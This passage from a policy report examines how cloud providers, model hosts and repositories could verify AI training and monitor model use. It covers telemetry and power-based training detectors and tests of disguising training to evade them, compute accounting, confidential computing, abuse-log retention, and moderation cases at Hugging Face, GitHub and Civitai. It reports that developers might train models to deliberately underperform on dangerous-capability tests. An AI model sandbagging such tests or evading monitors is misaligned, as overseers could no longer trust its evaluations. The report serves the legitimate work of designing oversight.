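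Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether a provider can tell training from other work. They recorded 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work, such as rendering graphics and mining cryptocurrency, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier used nine readings that the chips can report every second without slowing the job, including power draw, temperature and memory use. None of these gives the provider access to the customer's code or data. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time. It missed about 1 per cent of the training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the other jobs.

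Rahman and Tajdari then tried to defeat their own classifier. Over five rounds, they devised new ways to disguise training, then retrained the classifier on the results. Its accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent on kinds of disguise it had not seen before, or 92.2 per cent if the average includes disguises designed with knowledge of how earlier versions worked. On the hardest cases, its accuracy was between 43 and 87 per cent. A provider could not rely on this classifier alone to catch a customer with capable engineers and a strong reason to hide its training.

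The other two studies use physical measurements, which do not depend on what the chips report. The classifier in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) detected 94 to 100 per cent of undisguised training, with its threshold set so that it labelled no genuine inference or non-AI job as training.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, ask how much an outsider could learn from a power meter for a whole facility. In each step of training, the chips calculate at high power and then exchange results at lower power. This cycle repeats about once a second, creating a rhythm in the facility's electricity use. The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the researchers adapted a sonar method for following a signal as its frequency changes. The method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised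 training runs in five-minute samples, with false alarms in 1 per cent of samples without a dominant training run.

They also tested eight ways of hiding the rhythm, and only an extreme version of one worked, hiding up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples. Over a whole day, however, the detection method still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs that used this disguise. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result. If that ratio held for a large model, a developer would have to rent about 1.9 to 3.7 times as many chip-hours. The extra hours would appear on the provider's bill, so the disguise could make the job easier to find by its size.

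These results remove some of the doubts about the 95 per cent figure. Rahman and Tajdari tested nine chip models from four generations, and a classifier trained on one type of data-centre chip was usually more than 90 per cent accurate on another. But their largest machine had eight chips, whereas a frontier training run needs tens of thousands. They also ran all the jobs themselves, so the first reservation still applies. Kimpson and colleagues used simulated electricity data, and other computing work with a similar rhythm also triggers their detector.

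The rental arrangement also affects what a provider can see. Rahman and Tajdari assume a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the software that manages the machine. Some customers rent "bare metal", which means they rent the whole machine and run all the software on it. The provider would then have less reason to trust readings that pass through that software, though it would still control the network and could meter the electricity.

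A classifier also needs regular retraining, because developers change their model designs and training methods. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware could pool labelled data. That would give smaller providers examples of large jobs, which they rarely see themselves.

### Why most alarms would be false

Accuracy figures are misleading when what a classifier is meant to detect is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that cloud providers handle 10,000 large jobs a year, of which 20 are training runs that developers must report to the government. A classifier that misjudges 5 per cent of reportable runs and 5 per cent of other jobs would find 19 of the 20 reportable runs, but it would also wrongly flag 499 of the other 9,980 jobs.

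The provider now has 518 alarms, and fewer than one in 25 is correct. Suspending every flagged customer would interrupt 499 lawful jobs to stop 19 unlawful ones, even on the generous assumption that none of the 19 developers had notified the government. A classifier that never raised an alarm would classify 99.8 per cent of the jobs correctly, compared with 95 per cent for this one.

Better classifiers help, but perhaps less than expected. The next table applies the error rates from two of the 2026 studies to the same invented set of jobs.

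| Error rates used | Reportable runs found, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent in both directions | 19 | 499 |
| Rahman and Tajdari: 1.1 per cent missed, 3.06 per cent wrongly flagged | About 20 | 305 |
| Kimpson and colleagues, simulated: 4 per cent missed, 1 per cent wrongly flagged | About 19 | 100 |

Even these numbers overstate how useful the classifiers would be to a regulator, because both studies measured how well a system recognises training in general, not training above a legal threshold. Many of the 9,980 other jobs would presumably be smaller training runs, which a perfect detector of training would flag even though a regulator would not want them reported.

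A provider can adjust how certain the classifier must be before it raises an alarm. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to prefer a sensitive setting, and a provider to prefer a less sensitive one that flags fewer legitimate customers. This difference in interests makes delegation risky. If the law leaves the setting to the provider, the provider can comply while finding very little.

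### Using declarations and human reviewers

Heim and colleagues would use a classifier only alongside other checks. In their example process, the provider first lists the hardware configurations that can efficiently train a frontier model, and applies the remaining steps only to customers who use them. It verifies these customers' identities and asks them to declare what they intend to run. It then compares each declaration with the classifier's result, and a person investigates if the result is uncertain or the two disagree.

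In the invented example, suppose that 17 of the 20 developers with reportable runs declare them honestly. The provider can ask those 17 for proof that they notified the government, and it needs the classifier only to find the other three. That search is harder because only three concealed runs remain among 9,983 jobs. At the same error rates, the classifier would probably find all three, but it would also raise about 499 false alarms.

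Reviewers can now use the declarations from the 499 lawful customers to start clearing them. In minutes, they can clear a weather service that has run forecasts on the same cluster for four years, or a company whose declared chatbot has the constant internet traffic that a chatbot needs. If they clear 450 of the 499 this way, 49 lawful customers remain. A developer with something to hide will also try to submit a plausible declaration, so suppose one of the three succeeds. That leaves 51 cases, two of which involve a developer with something to hide.

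The provider can then question those 51 customers, as banks ask clients to explain suspicious transactions. A developer who claims to have trained ten small models should have ten sets of training logs and ten finished models, with dates that match the provider's usage records. The customer can volunteer this evidence, so the provider does not have to search the customer's files. The provider has now found 19 of the 20 reportable runs and has questioned 49 innocent customers in detail instead of 499.

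The result depends heavily on the reviewers, who may be too quick to clear developers with good cover stories or so cautious that they keep questioning customers who have done nothing wrong. Follow-up also takes time. Where a developer must notify the government before training begins, a two-month review may finish after much of the training is complete.

Counting each job's computing before classifying it reduces false alarms more than any of the improved classifiers would. Suppose only 100 of the 10,000 jobs used enough computing to have reached 10^26 operations. These 100 include all 20 reportable runs, so a classifier with a 5 per cent error rate would raise four false alarms among the other 80.

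### How many operations the job used

Compute accounting estimates the size of a job, or of everything a customer has run. Avellar and Grunewald give the standard formula:

operations = peak speed × utilisation × seconds × number of chips

Peak speed is the largest number of operations that one chip can perform in a second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that chips achieve in practice, and it is always below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another. The provider's billing system records how many chips a customer used and for how long. The manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but the provider must measure or assume the utilisation.

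Heim and colleagues estimate that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. The formula allows anyone to check this. Nvidia's published peak for the fastest standard version of the H100 is about 9.89 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, a common format for training. Ninety days are 7.776 million seconds. The number of chips required is therefore

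10^26 ÷ (9.89 × 10^14 × 0.34 × 7.776 × 10^6) ≈ 38,000.

Heim and colleagues do not state the peak speed behind their estimate. Their other figures imply about 6.3 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 64 per cent of the published peak. They may have allowed a margin or had another reason for using a lower figure. A slower version of the H100, with a peak of about 7.6 × 10^14, would explain only part of the gap, because the estimate would then be about 50,000 chips. At the higher published peak, their 60,000 chips would perform nearly 1.6 × 10^26 operations in the 90 days.

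| Assumed peak, operations a second | Utilisation | H100 chips needed for 90 days | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.3 × 10^14, implied by Heim and colleagues | 34 per cent | 60,000 | 130 million |
| 9.89 × 10^14, published for 16-bit arithmetic | 34 per cent | 38,000 | 83 million |
| 9.89 × 10^14, published for 16-bit arithmetic | 50 per cent | 26,000 | 56 million |
| 19.8 × 10^14, published for 8-bit arithmetic | 34 per cent | 19,000 | 41 million |

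A provider that chose the wrong row could miss the run it was looking for. The silent developer needed only 72 million chip-hours to pass 10^26 operations, because its chips achieved about 40 per cent of the published 16-bit peak. Its provider would have missed the run if it had investigated only customers above 130 million chip-hours, or even only those above 83 million.

The number format matters as much. The H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit numbers, and some developers now use 8-bit numbers for part of their training. Nvidia also advertises a peak speed twice as high again for calculations in which the chip can skip half of the numbers. A law based on a count of "operations" should therefore specify which peak speed providers must use and what utilisation to assume if they cannot measure it. Otherwise two providers could honestly report totals for the same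 job that differ by a factor of three.

As a first screen, the provider can assume that its H100s ran at full speed throughout. No H100 does this in practice, so the assumption gives the minimum number of chip-hours a training run could take. A run of 10^26 operations takes at least 28 million chip-hours in 16-bit arithmetic and 14 million in 8-bit. Considering only work on its own H100s, the provider can safely ignore any customer below the minimum for the fastest format that might have been used. It needs better data on customers above that minimum.

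A cloud provider can tell how much work a customer's chips are doing from counters on the chips that record how many instructions have been executed, or from the traffic to and from the chips' memory. Power draw also helps, but it does not rise in strict proportion to the work done, so the provider would have to calibrate it for each type of chip. Heim and colleagues think that the provider's terms of service should state clearly how it collects, stores and uses such data.

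Even precise measurements usually give only an upper limit for any single model, because developers also use their rented chips to test designs, restart failed runs and serve finished models to customers, often on the same cluster. The provider must classify workloads to divide the total among these activities, so classification errors carry over into the accounts. Heim and colleagues call accounting feasible for large training and inference jobs, but they do not claim that a provider can state the exact size of every model on its machines.

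A total of chip-hours at the end of training is of little use for enforcing a duty to notify before training. Ansari reports that Egan and Heim propose that providers track each customer's accumulated chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of the legal threshold. The silent developer's 30,000 chips together performed 1.2 × 10^19 useful operations a second. A warning at a quarter of the threshold would have reached its provider on about day 24, more than two months before the model passed the threshold of 10^26 operations. A provider could act even earlier by asking for a declaration whenever a customer reserves enough chips to pass the threshold during the contract.

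Avellar and Grunewald propose regular audits based on the same accounts. A cloud provider would compile records of which chips it allocated to whom, calculate each customer's total, compare that with the hours it billed, and report to the Commerce Department or an accredited auditor twice a year. They had in mind a possible limit on how much computing foreign cloud companies could sell to certain customers, which a twice-yearly report could enforce reasonably well. It would not give advance notice of training, because a 90-day run could begin and end between two reports.

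They describe these audits as novel, moderately effective and relatively invasive. Each audit would also miss whatever the customer rented from other providers.

This work would still be needed if large clusters had to be registered. The 2023 executive order also required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations a second with sufficiently fast networking. A cluster would need about 101,000 H100s, running at their published 16-bit peak, to reach that speed. The silent developer's 30,000 chips fell far below it, but they could pass the order's threshold for a training run in just over three months.

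### Which code and data went into the model

A provider may know the customer, the type of job and the number of operations without knowing what the model has learned. This matters when a rule depends on the training data, as in the 2023 executive order, which had special reporting requirements for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. To check a developer's statement about its data, a provider would have to read the developer's files. Providers generally promise not to do that without permission, except when necessary to keep their systems running or comply with a legal order.

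Confidential computing might let a developer prove such a statement without showing the provider its files. It relies on a protected area of a chip, called a trusted execution environment, which hides code and data from the machine's owner. When a program runs in this area, the chip can use its secret cryptographic key to sign a statement that identifies the program and gives its result. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature.

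For example, a regulator could publish a program that looks for biological sequences in a data set. The developer would run it in the protected area and send the provider only the signed result. The provider would learn whether the approved program had found any sequences, without seeing the data. In principle, a developer could prove in a similar way that it had trained on that data set, or that it had run a required safety test and obtained a particular score.

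The H100 already has a trusted execution environment, and cloud companies were beginning to offer the feature in 2024. Heim and colleagues cautioned that nobody had fully validated these uses in commercial operation. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues reported in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that confidential computing on AI chips did not yet support jobs that used several chips together, though Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Proofs about frontier training would first need that support. Developers would also need software that could connect the signed statements from thousands of chips into a reliable account of one training run.

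Petrie and colleagues propose building that capability into future hardware. A second processor, sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, would monitor the instructions and data going in and out of the chip. It would sign statements about the chip's work, and a system would combine these into a claim such as "this model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations". If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys. The regulator would no longer have to rely on the provider's calculations, which depend on an estimate of utilisation.

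Ansari classes on-chip metering as needing further research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely. Using the H100's existing counters would be cheaper, but engineers designed them for debugging and the chip's control software can access them. They would suit a provider checking a cooperative customer better than a regulator checking one determined to cheat. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists resistance to physical tampering, protection of trade secrets, and cost among the unresolved problems.

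Cryptography also cannot show that a developer has disclosed everything. A signed statement may prove that one training run used only approved data, while the developer used other data in a second run on different chips. The provider can look for the second run by comparing the signed statements with the developer's bill. If the developer rented 72 million chip-hours and its statements account for 60 million, it still has to explain the other 12 million. At the silent developer's speed, those chip-hours would be enough to train a model with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations.

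A genuine safety test can also mislead. Petrie and colleagues warn that a developer might train a model to do badly on tests for dangerous abilities, so that a correctly signed score would make the model look safer than it is. Their hardware might help show that no such training took place, but they consider this very difficult to do while keeping the developer's methods private.

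## Checks a model host can make

Model hosts handle the finished model, not the training run. A host that runs the model for users can see how they use it and stop them, while a repository can check only the file and the uploader's description.

Suppose a man wants fake nude pictures of a colleague. If he sends her photograph to a host that runs an image model, the host receives the photograph, his instructions and the resulting picture, and can link all three to his account. It can withhold the picture, close the account and report him. If he instead downloads a model from a repository and runs it at home, the repository records the download, which looks the same as a download by someone with a harmless purpose.

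### What serving hosts record

*Beyond Training* rates twenty methods of governing deployed models, based mainly on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon. Anthropic and OpenAI serve their own models, while Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock also serve models from other developers. The study does not rate Microsoft's service separately because it treats the service as OpenAI's models with Microsoft's business controls added.

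Major companies already have working technology for fifteen of the twenty methods. This rating covers only whether the technology exists, and a regulator might still find it inadequate. One author assigned the ratings, and a second rater rechecked seven of them and agreed exactly on five.

All four companies can trace a request to the account that sent it, but *Beyond Training* distinguishes this from a full know-your-customer check. A host may know that an account has a valid password and a working payment card but not who owns the company behind it. Anthropic collects identity documents or biometric data only in certain circumstances.

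Hosts limit how much new customers can use. OpenAI has five paid tiers, and customers reach the lowest after paying $5 and the highest after paying $1,000. Anthropic allows its lowest tier 50 requests a minute and its highest standard tier 4,000. A regulator could require hosts to carry out a proper identity check before raising a customer's limit above a certain level.

Hosts also count the tokens (short pieces of text) that the model reads and writes for every request. From these counts, a host could see that a customer had gone from 200 requests a day to 200,000, but not whether the customer had launched a homework app or a fraud. To tell the difference, the host needs the requests and answers themselves, which it keeps for a limited time, if at all.

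The table compares some of these periods. The Amazon entries come from *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, publishes for its European Sovereign Cloud. AWS warns that its services can vary by region.

| Service and models | What the host keeps for abuse checks | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own service | Abuse-monitoring logs | 30 days by default |
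| Google Vertex AI, standard tier | Abuse-monitoring logs | 90 days |
| Google Vertex AI, designated advanced models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable | Requests and answers | 60 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, OpenAI models with four exceptions | Only traffic that a classifier has flagged | Up to 30 days |
| Amazon Bedrock, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All requests and answers | Up to 30 days |

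If the police asked about a request 45 days after a customer sent it, Google might still have a record, but OpenAI and Amazon would normally have deleted theirs. Victims often take longer than that to notice fraud. But short retention periods protect lawful customers, since nobody can steal a conversation the host has deleted. A law could address both concerns by requiring a host to keep the relevant exchanges once it opens an investigation and letting it delete everything else on schedule.

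### From a flag to a suspension

In June 2026, the version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* on the company's main site described a fully automated process. Classifiers label each request and answer with a type of harm and a level of confidence. AWS then looks for repeated behaviour in the results. It may also run the classifiers on models that customers have modified through Bedrock.

Hosts need to look for repeated behaviour because single flags are unreliable. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one lawful request in 1,000 and catches 80 per cent of harmful ones. A lawful customer who sends 10,000 requests a month will get about 10 flags. A criminal who hides 200 harmful requests among 9,800 ordinary ones will get about 170 and be easy to find.

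A more careful criminal who hides 10 harmful requests among 9,990 ordinary ones will receive about 18 flags. If wrong flags occur at random, about 1.4 per cent of lawful customers, or 1,400 in every 100,000, will receive at least as many. A reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each of the 1,400 will need about 470 hours. A large host can manage that, but it would be absurd to suspend them all automatically. Wrong flags are also unlikely to be random. Virologists, crime novelists and security researchers will probably receive far more than their share, because their ordinary work resembles misuse.

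AWS treats images of child sexual abuse more strictly. It may compare uploaded pictures with known illegal images or use a classifier to recognise new ones. It may block the request and report the case to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that receives such reports.

For other suspected violations, AWS may email the address on the account to ask how the customer is using the service. It may suspend a customer who breaks the rules or fails to reply, so a lawful customer could lose access because nobody reads the account's email. The June edition mentioned only suspension from all of Bedrock, while the later European edition also allows AWS to suspend a customer's access to a single model and leave the others available.

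Anthropic has a similar range of penalties on its own service. According to *Beyond Training*, its safeguards team can slow, suspend or end a customer's access.

### Who reviews the flagged requests

The June edition stated that no person at AWS reviewed requests or answers and that Bedrock did not store them. The European edition, as it stood in November 2026, makes an exception for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. AWS stores all traffic to these models, and its staff may read anything a classifier has flagged. The difference between the editions may be partly regional, but the newer rule applies only to these two models.

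In this arrangement, the host does the review, not the developer. AWS does not share the stored requests and answers with developers, and AWS's *Data protection* says that developers cannot enter the accounts where Bedrock runs their models. So if someone misuses a Claude model through Bedrock, Anthropic may not see the conversation, even though it probably knows the most about how people get round that model's safeguards. The June edition did allow AWS to share classifier results with developers, which might show that a type of misuse was increasing but not how users were doing it.

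A law that made only developers responsible for monitoring use would not cover much of the use on Bedrock. The host needs its own duty to review flagged requests, and probably a way to tell the developer about a new attack method without sharing a customer's private conversations.

Customers can also obtain exemptions. Eligible Bedrock customers can ask AWS to keep none of their traffic to OpenAI's models. Members of a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards can do the same for the two Claude Fable models until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep their traffic for up to 30 days. The plan is for these customers to control the encryption keys and store the data themselves. OpenAI offers two exemptions on its own service. Under one, which requires its approval, OpenAI leaves customer content out of the monitoring logs. Under the other, it keeps no data.

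Some customers have good reasons to want an exemption from record-keeping. A law firm, for example, may have promised its clients confidentiality. But if someone later suspects an exempt customer, the host will have no records to examine. A regulator could reasonably allow exemptions only for customers who have passed a thorough identity check and monitor their own users. It would also need to decide who can open the records if the customer holds the encryption keys.

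AWS tells public-sector customers that developers' policies may restrict uses such as predictive policing, surveillance and facial recognition. Some of these restrictions are absolute, but a developer can grant exemptions from others through an approval process. The host's reviewers would have to know about these exemptions, or they might suspend a police force for a use the developer had approved.

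### Two sets of filters

When a host runs another company's model, the host's rules apply in addition to the developer's. Google checks for signs of child abuse in images that customers send to Anthropic's models, although Anthropic has its own filters. For models it designates, Google also keeps requests for 60 days, regardless of the developer's practice. *Beyond Training* points out that this gives regulators a second layer of checks that the developer cannot switch off, but that customers cannot adjust these checks or appeal against them.

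The filters vary widely. Amazon sells a filter that customers configure. OpenAI offers a free classifier, but application developers must send each text to it. Google lets customers set the strictness of its filters for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content, but its filters for child abuse and personal data are fixed. Anthropic applies its own policy on its own servers. If a law required only "output filtering", a host could comply by offering a filter, even if its riskiest customers set it to the weakest level.

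*Beyond Training* also rates how well its twenty methods would work against different opponents. It rates thirteen as adequate against a malicious user with few resources, six against a moderately capable user, and three against a user with the resources of a state. It rates none as adequate against a state that runs the model on its own machines. These ratings are the author's judgements, not results of trials.

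Serving hosts have safeguards that still work if someone tampers with the model. Further training can stop a model from refusing dangerous requests, but it does not affect a separate classifier, a limit on requests or the host's power to close an account. These safeguards do not apply to a person who downloads the model from a repository.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A repository must therefore decide about the model itself. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, examined how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai had done this. Hugging Face offers models of all kinds and had more than 300,000 model repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) by August 2023. GitHub is a general site for sharing software, including models. Civitai specialises in image models and had tens of thousands of them. Hugging Face and Civitai can also act as serving hosts,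 since they let people try some models on their sites.

A moderator can check a post by looking at it, but a model may contain illegal material that nobody can see by opening the file. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and researchers found that GPT-J, an open-weight model, had memorised at least 1 per cent of its data. Someone who knows the right opening words can recover a memorised passage. Gorwa and Veale argue that easily recoverable material is much like a compressed file, so a repository that hosts the model is in effect hosting the material.

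A model can also produce things that were not in its training data in that form, such as an imitation of an artist's style, a person's voice saying new words, or a biography assembled from facts scattered across the web. The law on such outputs is much less clear. British law on child abuse images covers data that someone can convert into a realistic indecent image of a child, which presumably includes some image models. Whether a model that imitates an artist infringes copyright depends on the country and on questions that courts had not settled when Gorwa and Veale wrote. The repository usually has no access to the training data, so it may discover the problem only after many people have used the model.

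Models are also tools that can serve harmless or harmful purposes. Gorwa and Veale say a repository can judge a model by what its developer intended, what people have done with it, or what they could do with it. Intention is the easiest to assess because the model's name and description often reveal it. Finding actual misuse requires monitoring what happens outside the site, and predicting possible misuse requires expert testing. A strict rule about possible misuse could also exclude almost every capable general model.

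Checks become harder when users combine files, because inspecting a single file can't reveal what it will produce with another. Civitai hosted models that produced pornography and models that reproduced celebrities' faces. A moderator might consider each acceptable alone, but a user could combine them to make sexual images of a real person who had not consented.

### Hard cases at Hugging Face

In June 2022, the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to Hugging Face. He had trained GPT-J on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the website 4chan, then let the chatbot publish more than 30,000 posts there. Visitors to Hugging Face could download the model or try it in their browser. One researcher who entered harmless tweets got a racial slur and an antisemitic conspiracy theory in reply.

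Hugging Face had no content policy for such a case. Three days after the upload, its chief executive criticised the experiment but suggested that the model could stay if Kilcher added warnings and switched off the features that made it easy for lay people to use. The staff discussed the matter in public. They considered restricting the model to researchers but could not find a licence or gate that would ensure people used it only for research, and they eventually blocked all access.

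Hugging Face made a more questionable decision in 2023, when it removed a model that could apparently make China's leader, Xi Jinping, sing. The stated reason was that the underlying software's licence prohibited political use. Hugging Face first concealed part of the removal request and later said that the request came from the rights holder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether Chinese officials had applied pressure. Another model, whose name compared Xi to Winnie the Pooh, disappeared without a published request.

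In 2021, a Beijing industry body asked GitHub to remove similar software because it broke Chinese law. GitHub apparently did not remove it worldwide, since much of it remained available in Europe. So one site might keep a political satire despite a government's objection, while another removes it under a developer's licence. A safety law that delegates decisions to repositories would need to prevent such licences from being used to remove lawful criticism.

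### Hard cases at GitHub

GitHub had dealt with dual-use software for years before people began sharing AI models on the site. In October 2020, it removed youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after the American recording industry complained that it broke copyright protections. GitHub restored the program after public protest and legal advice that the complaint was based on a misunderstanding of how it worked. GitHub then set up a $1 million fund to help developers contest similar complaints. Few small repositories could pay for the legal and technical analysis that such disputes require.

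The following year, GitHub removed code that demonstrated an attack on flaws in Microsoft's email server software. Hackers were already exploiting the flaws, but security researchers objected to the removal because they routinely publish such code after a manufacturer has issued a fix, so that others can test their defences. They were also more suspicious because Microsoft owns GitHub. GitHub drafted a rule against tools that supported active attacks, consulted its users and then adopted a narrower one, which applies when attackers use GitHub's own servers to deliver malicious software. This allowed GitHub to interrupt an attack while leaving the code available to researchers. A repository could similarly disable automated access to a hacking model but allow manual downloads, although one manual download is enough to run the model elsewhere.

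GitHub also treated two tools for making fake images differently. Faceswap can put any face on any other, which has satirical and artistic uses. GitHub left it online, although its contributors often used anonymous accounts because they knew how people might misuse it. In 2018, GitHub apparently required users to log in before downloading it, but lifted that restriction in 2019. DeepNude, which appeared in 2019, altered photographs of clothed women to make them look naked. After its creator withdrew it, GitHub quickly removed copies that other people had uploaded, but several were available on the site in autumn 2023.

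### Hard cases at Civitai

Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. Its staff said they had copied their terms of service from a standard text and that none of them was a lawyer. When an artist complained about a model that imitated his style, Civitai emailed him to announce a contest for the best imitation.

After complaints from users, including some about models that produced girls who looked underage, Civitai published detailed rules in mid-2023. They prohibited sexual images of real people and a wide range of illegal material. The site sent every uploaded image to Rekognition, an Amazon image classifier. A human moderator also reviewed new images from models that uploaders had marked as representing real people or minors, but people who wanted to make illegal images had a reason not to mark their models.

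In August 2023, the news site 404 Media found many models on Civitai that their makers had explicitly designed to produce pornography, often using pictures taken from Reddit without consent. Some uploaders hid a person's identity behind a code word, so a search for the person's name would find nothing. Civitai also let users offer rewards for models of specific real people.

When Civitai tightened its rules, some users downloaded their favourite celebrity models in case the site later removed them. In April 2024, Civitai introduced a private storage service called Vault, which it advertised as a way to keep access to models after they were deleted from the site. A regulator who counted only the pages Civitai removed would overestimate the effect of its moderation.

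### Gates, licences, scans and staff

Repositories can make a risky model harder to obtain without removing it. They can turn off the demo on its page, leave it out of lists of popular models, or require an account to download it. These measures discourage curious visitors and people acting on impulse, but hardly affect anyone who knows how to run a model.

Hugging Face also lets uploaders require users to accept a contract and give contact details before downloading. At the time of Gorwa and Veale's study, it did not verify those details, so users could give a false name. For Llama 2, a language model from Meta, Hugging Face gave access only to email addresses on a list that Meta supplied. Such restrictions can work only as long as nobody who has the file shares it. Meta had restricted its original LLaMA model to researchers, but someone soon shared it over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network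 with no central host.

Licences can prohibit harmful uses. The OpenRAIL licences, which Hugging Face promoted, forbid uses such as predicting criminality or making realistic images of people without disclosing that the images are artificial. The share of Hugging Face model repositories with an OpenRAIL licence rose from 0.54 per cent in September 2022 to 9.81 per cent four months later. But uploaders often lack the money or motivation to enforce these terms.

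If a repository enforces licence terms, it has to decide, for example, whether an image is "realistic", and the answer may differ between licences. Gorwa and Veale think a repository should recognise only a list of approved licences whose terms it can enforce. Such a list would have excluded the vague ban on political activity that Hugging Face cited in the Xi case.

Automatic scanning can help find models whose uploaders advertise their purpose. A repository can search names and descriptions for suspicious words, run a classifier on sample images, and send doubtful cases to staff who try to elicit harmful outputs from the model. Gorwa and Veale recommend this combination, but find little evidence that software can seriously assess a whole model. They also describe complaints on Civitai that automatic filters removed legitimate models and left up others that depicted children.

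A repository can also ask developers to include a filter with the model file, but the filter is usually separate from the model's weights, so a user can remove it by deleting a few lines of code. Researchers have tried to build restrictions into the weights, but developers would have to specify the possible harms during training.

Complaints from outsiders could compensate for some of these weaknesses. A victim may know that a model produces images of her even if nothing on its page reveals it. Gorwa and Veale propose standard "evidence packs" that would tell complainants what to provide, such as the instructions that produced an illegal image or proof of misuse elsewhere. European law generally holds hosts liable if they fail to act on a sufficiently precise notice of illegal content. That system works poorly for complaints that need scientific analysis, and evidence packs would make such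 complaints easier for a small repository to check.

### What makes repositories change their rules

In the cases that Gorwa and Veale studied, repositories usually changed their rules after a public dispute. Hugging Face published a content policy in August 2022, two months after the GPT-4chan affair. The first version set clear rules for comments but only invited discussion about rules for models. In June 2023, the firm extended its rules to models and began to consider a model's origin, how its developers handled it and how people used it. Of the eleven sites that Gorwa and Veale compared in November 2023, nine had a content policy, but only Hugging Face's and GitHub's explicitly covered more than outputs and uses.

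Gorwa and Veale suggest that Civitai wrote its 2023 rules partly to improve its reputation with investors, and it raised $5 million that year. However, Marc Andreessen, whose firm led the funding round, had recently published a manifesto against "trust and safety", so investors do not necessarily want stricter moderation.

Payment firms have more direct influence over a site that charges its users. In autumn 2023, Civitai announced tokens that users could buy to train models and use other paid features. Gorwa and Veale expect governments and campaigners to pressure the worst sites through their payment or advertising companies. This could work faster than a new law, since a site that lost its card payments would have to change its rules or find other income.

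Payment firms would nevertheless make poor safety regulators. They have no special knowledge of models, and they would probably act on whatever threatened their reputation. A site might respond by removing lawful adult material while keeping a model that helped people write malicious software. Pressure from payment firms also doesn't work on a site with no revenue. Shoggoth, launched in 2023, distributes models directly between users' computers and is designed to resist moderation, so there may be no company to cut off.

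### What a host could certify before listing a model

The cases suggest that a repository should certify specific facts about a model, not that the model is safe. The following certificates seem realistic.

| What the host certifies | How it would check | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It knows who uploaded the file | Verify the uploader's identity | A known person may upload a harmful model |
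| The page breaks no rule | Scan the name, description and sample images, and have staff review doubtful cases | The uploader may conceal the model's purpose |
| The model gave certain results in certain tests | Run the listed file on a fixed set of requests | The model may have abilities that the tests missed |
| The file on offer is the one it tested | Compare a digital fingerprint computed from the file | Someone may modify the model after downloading it |

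A serving host, unlike a repository, could add that certain filters were active and that it would suspend customers who misused the model.

The host should ideally run the tests itself, because a dishonest developer could test a different model, hide bad results or refuse to run the test. Amazon and Google already offer tools for testing models, but *Beyond Training* notes that neither cryptographically signs the results. If the repository tests the same file it lists, the developer cannot substitute another. The developer could still have trained the model to perform badly on tests of dangerous abilities, as Petrie and colleagues warned in connection with signed safety tests.

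Testing whether a model can generate child abuse images may itself create an illegal image. The repository would need legal permission to run these tests, or an authorised body would have to run them instead.

Cost limits how many models a repository can test. Suppose an automatic scan costs 10 cents and a full expert test costs $2,000. Scanning 20,000 models would cost $2,000, while fully testing them all would cost $40 million. That is eight times what the model host Civitai raised in 2023, when it reportedly had fewer than ten employees. Scanning all 20,000 and fully testing only the 500 that looked most dangerous would cost just over $1 million.

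The site would have to choose those 500 before listing them, because if it waited to see which models became popular, thousands of people would already have copies. It would do better to delay publishing models with particular features, such as the ability to generate realistic people, and release the rest after a scan.

Charging uploaders would raise the money, but it could exclude useful work. In August 2023, the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face included a speech recognition model that a Brazilian PhD student had adapted from one by Facebook. A $2,000 fee might well have kept it off the site. Large developers can more easily pay to test their original models, but those results would not cover versions that other people modified.

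AWS has already set a small precedent for charging the customer. In its June edition, it warned that it might bill customers for a failed attempt to customise a model on Bedrock if automated tests found that the model's responses broke the original developer's terms. Those customers are businesses that have chosen to pay for a service. For free uploads by students and hobbyists, it would probably be fairer if the repository paid for the scan and a public body or industry fund paid for any expert test. Gorwa and Veale likewise argue that repositories cannot examine every model for every harm and will need to share the work with outsiders.

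Each of these checks also gives the host something worth stealing. Identity checks produce copies of passports, and monitoring produces a store of private conversations. AWS's plan to let some customers hold the encryption keys would reduce the damage if those conversations were stolen. A repository that delays publication must keep the most dangerous uploads on its servers while staff test them. If a thief copies one of those models and publishes it elsewhere, the repository's later decision not to list it will make little difference.

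## What online platforms and banks show about delegated checks

For decades, governments have required private firms to check their customers, and researchers have measured some of the results. Online platforms handle complaints about copyright, hate speech and images of child abuse, while banks look for money laundering. These checks differ from checks on AI developers, but they show how firms behave once the law requires them to check their customers.

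### Copyright complaints in the United States

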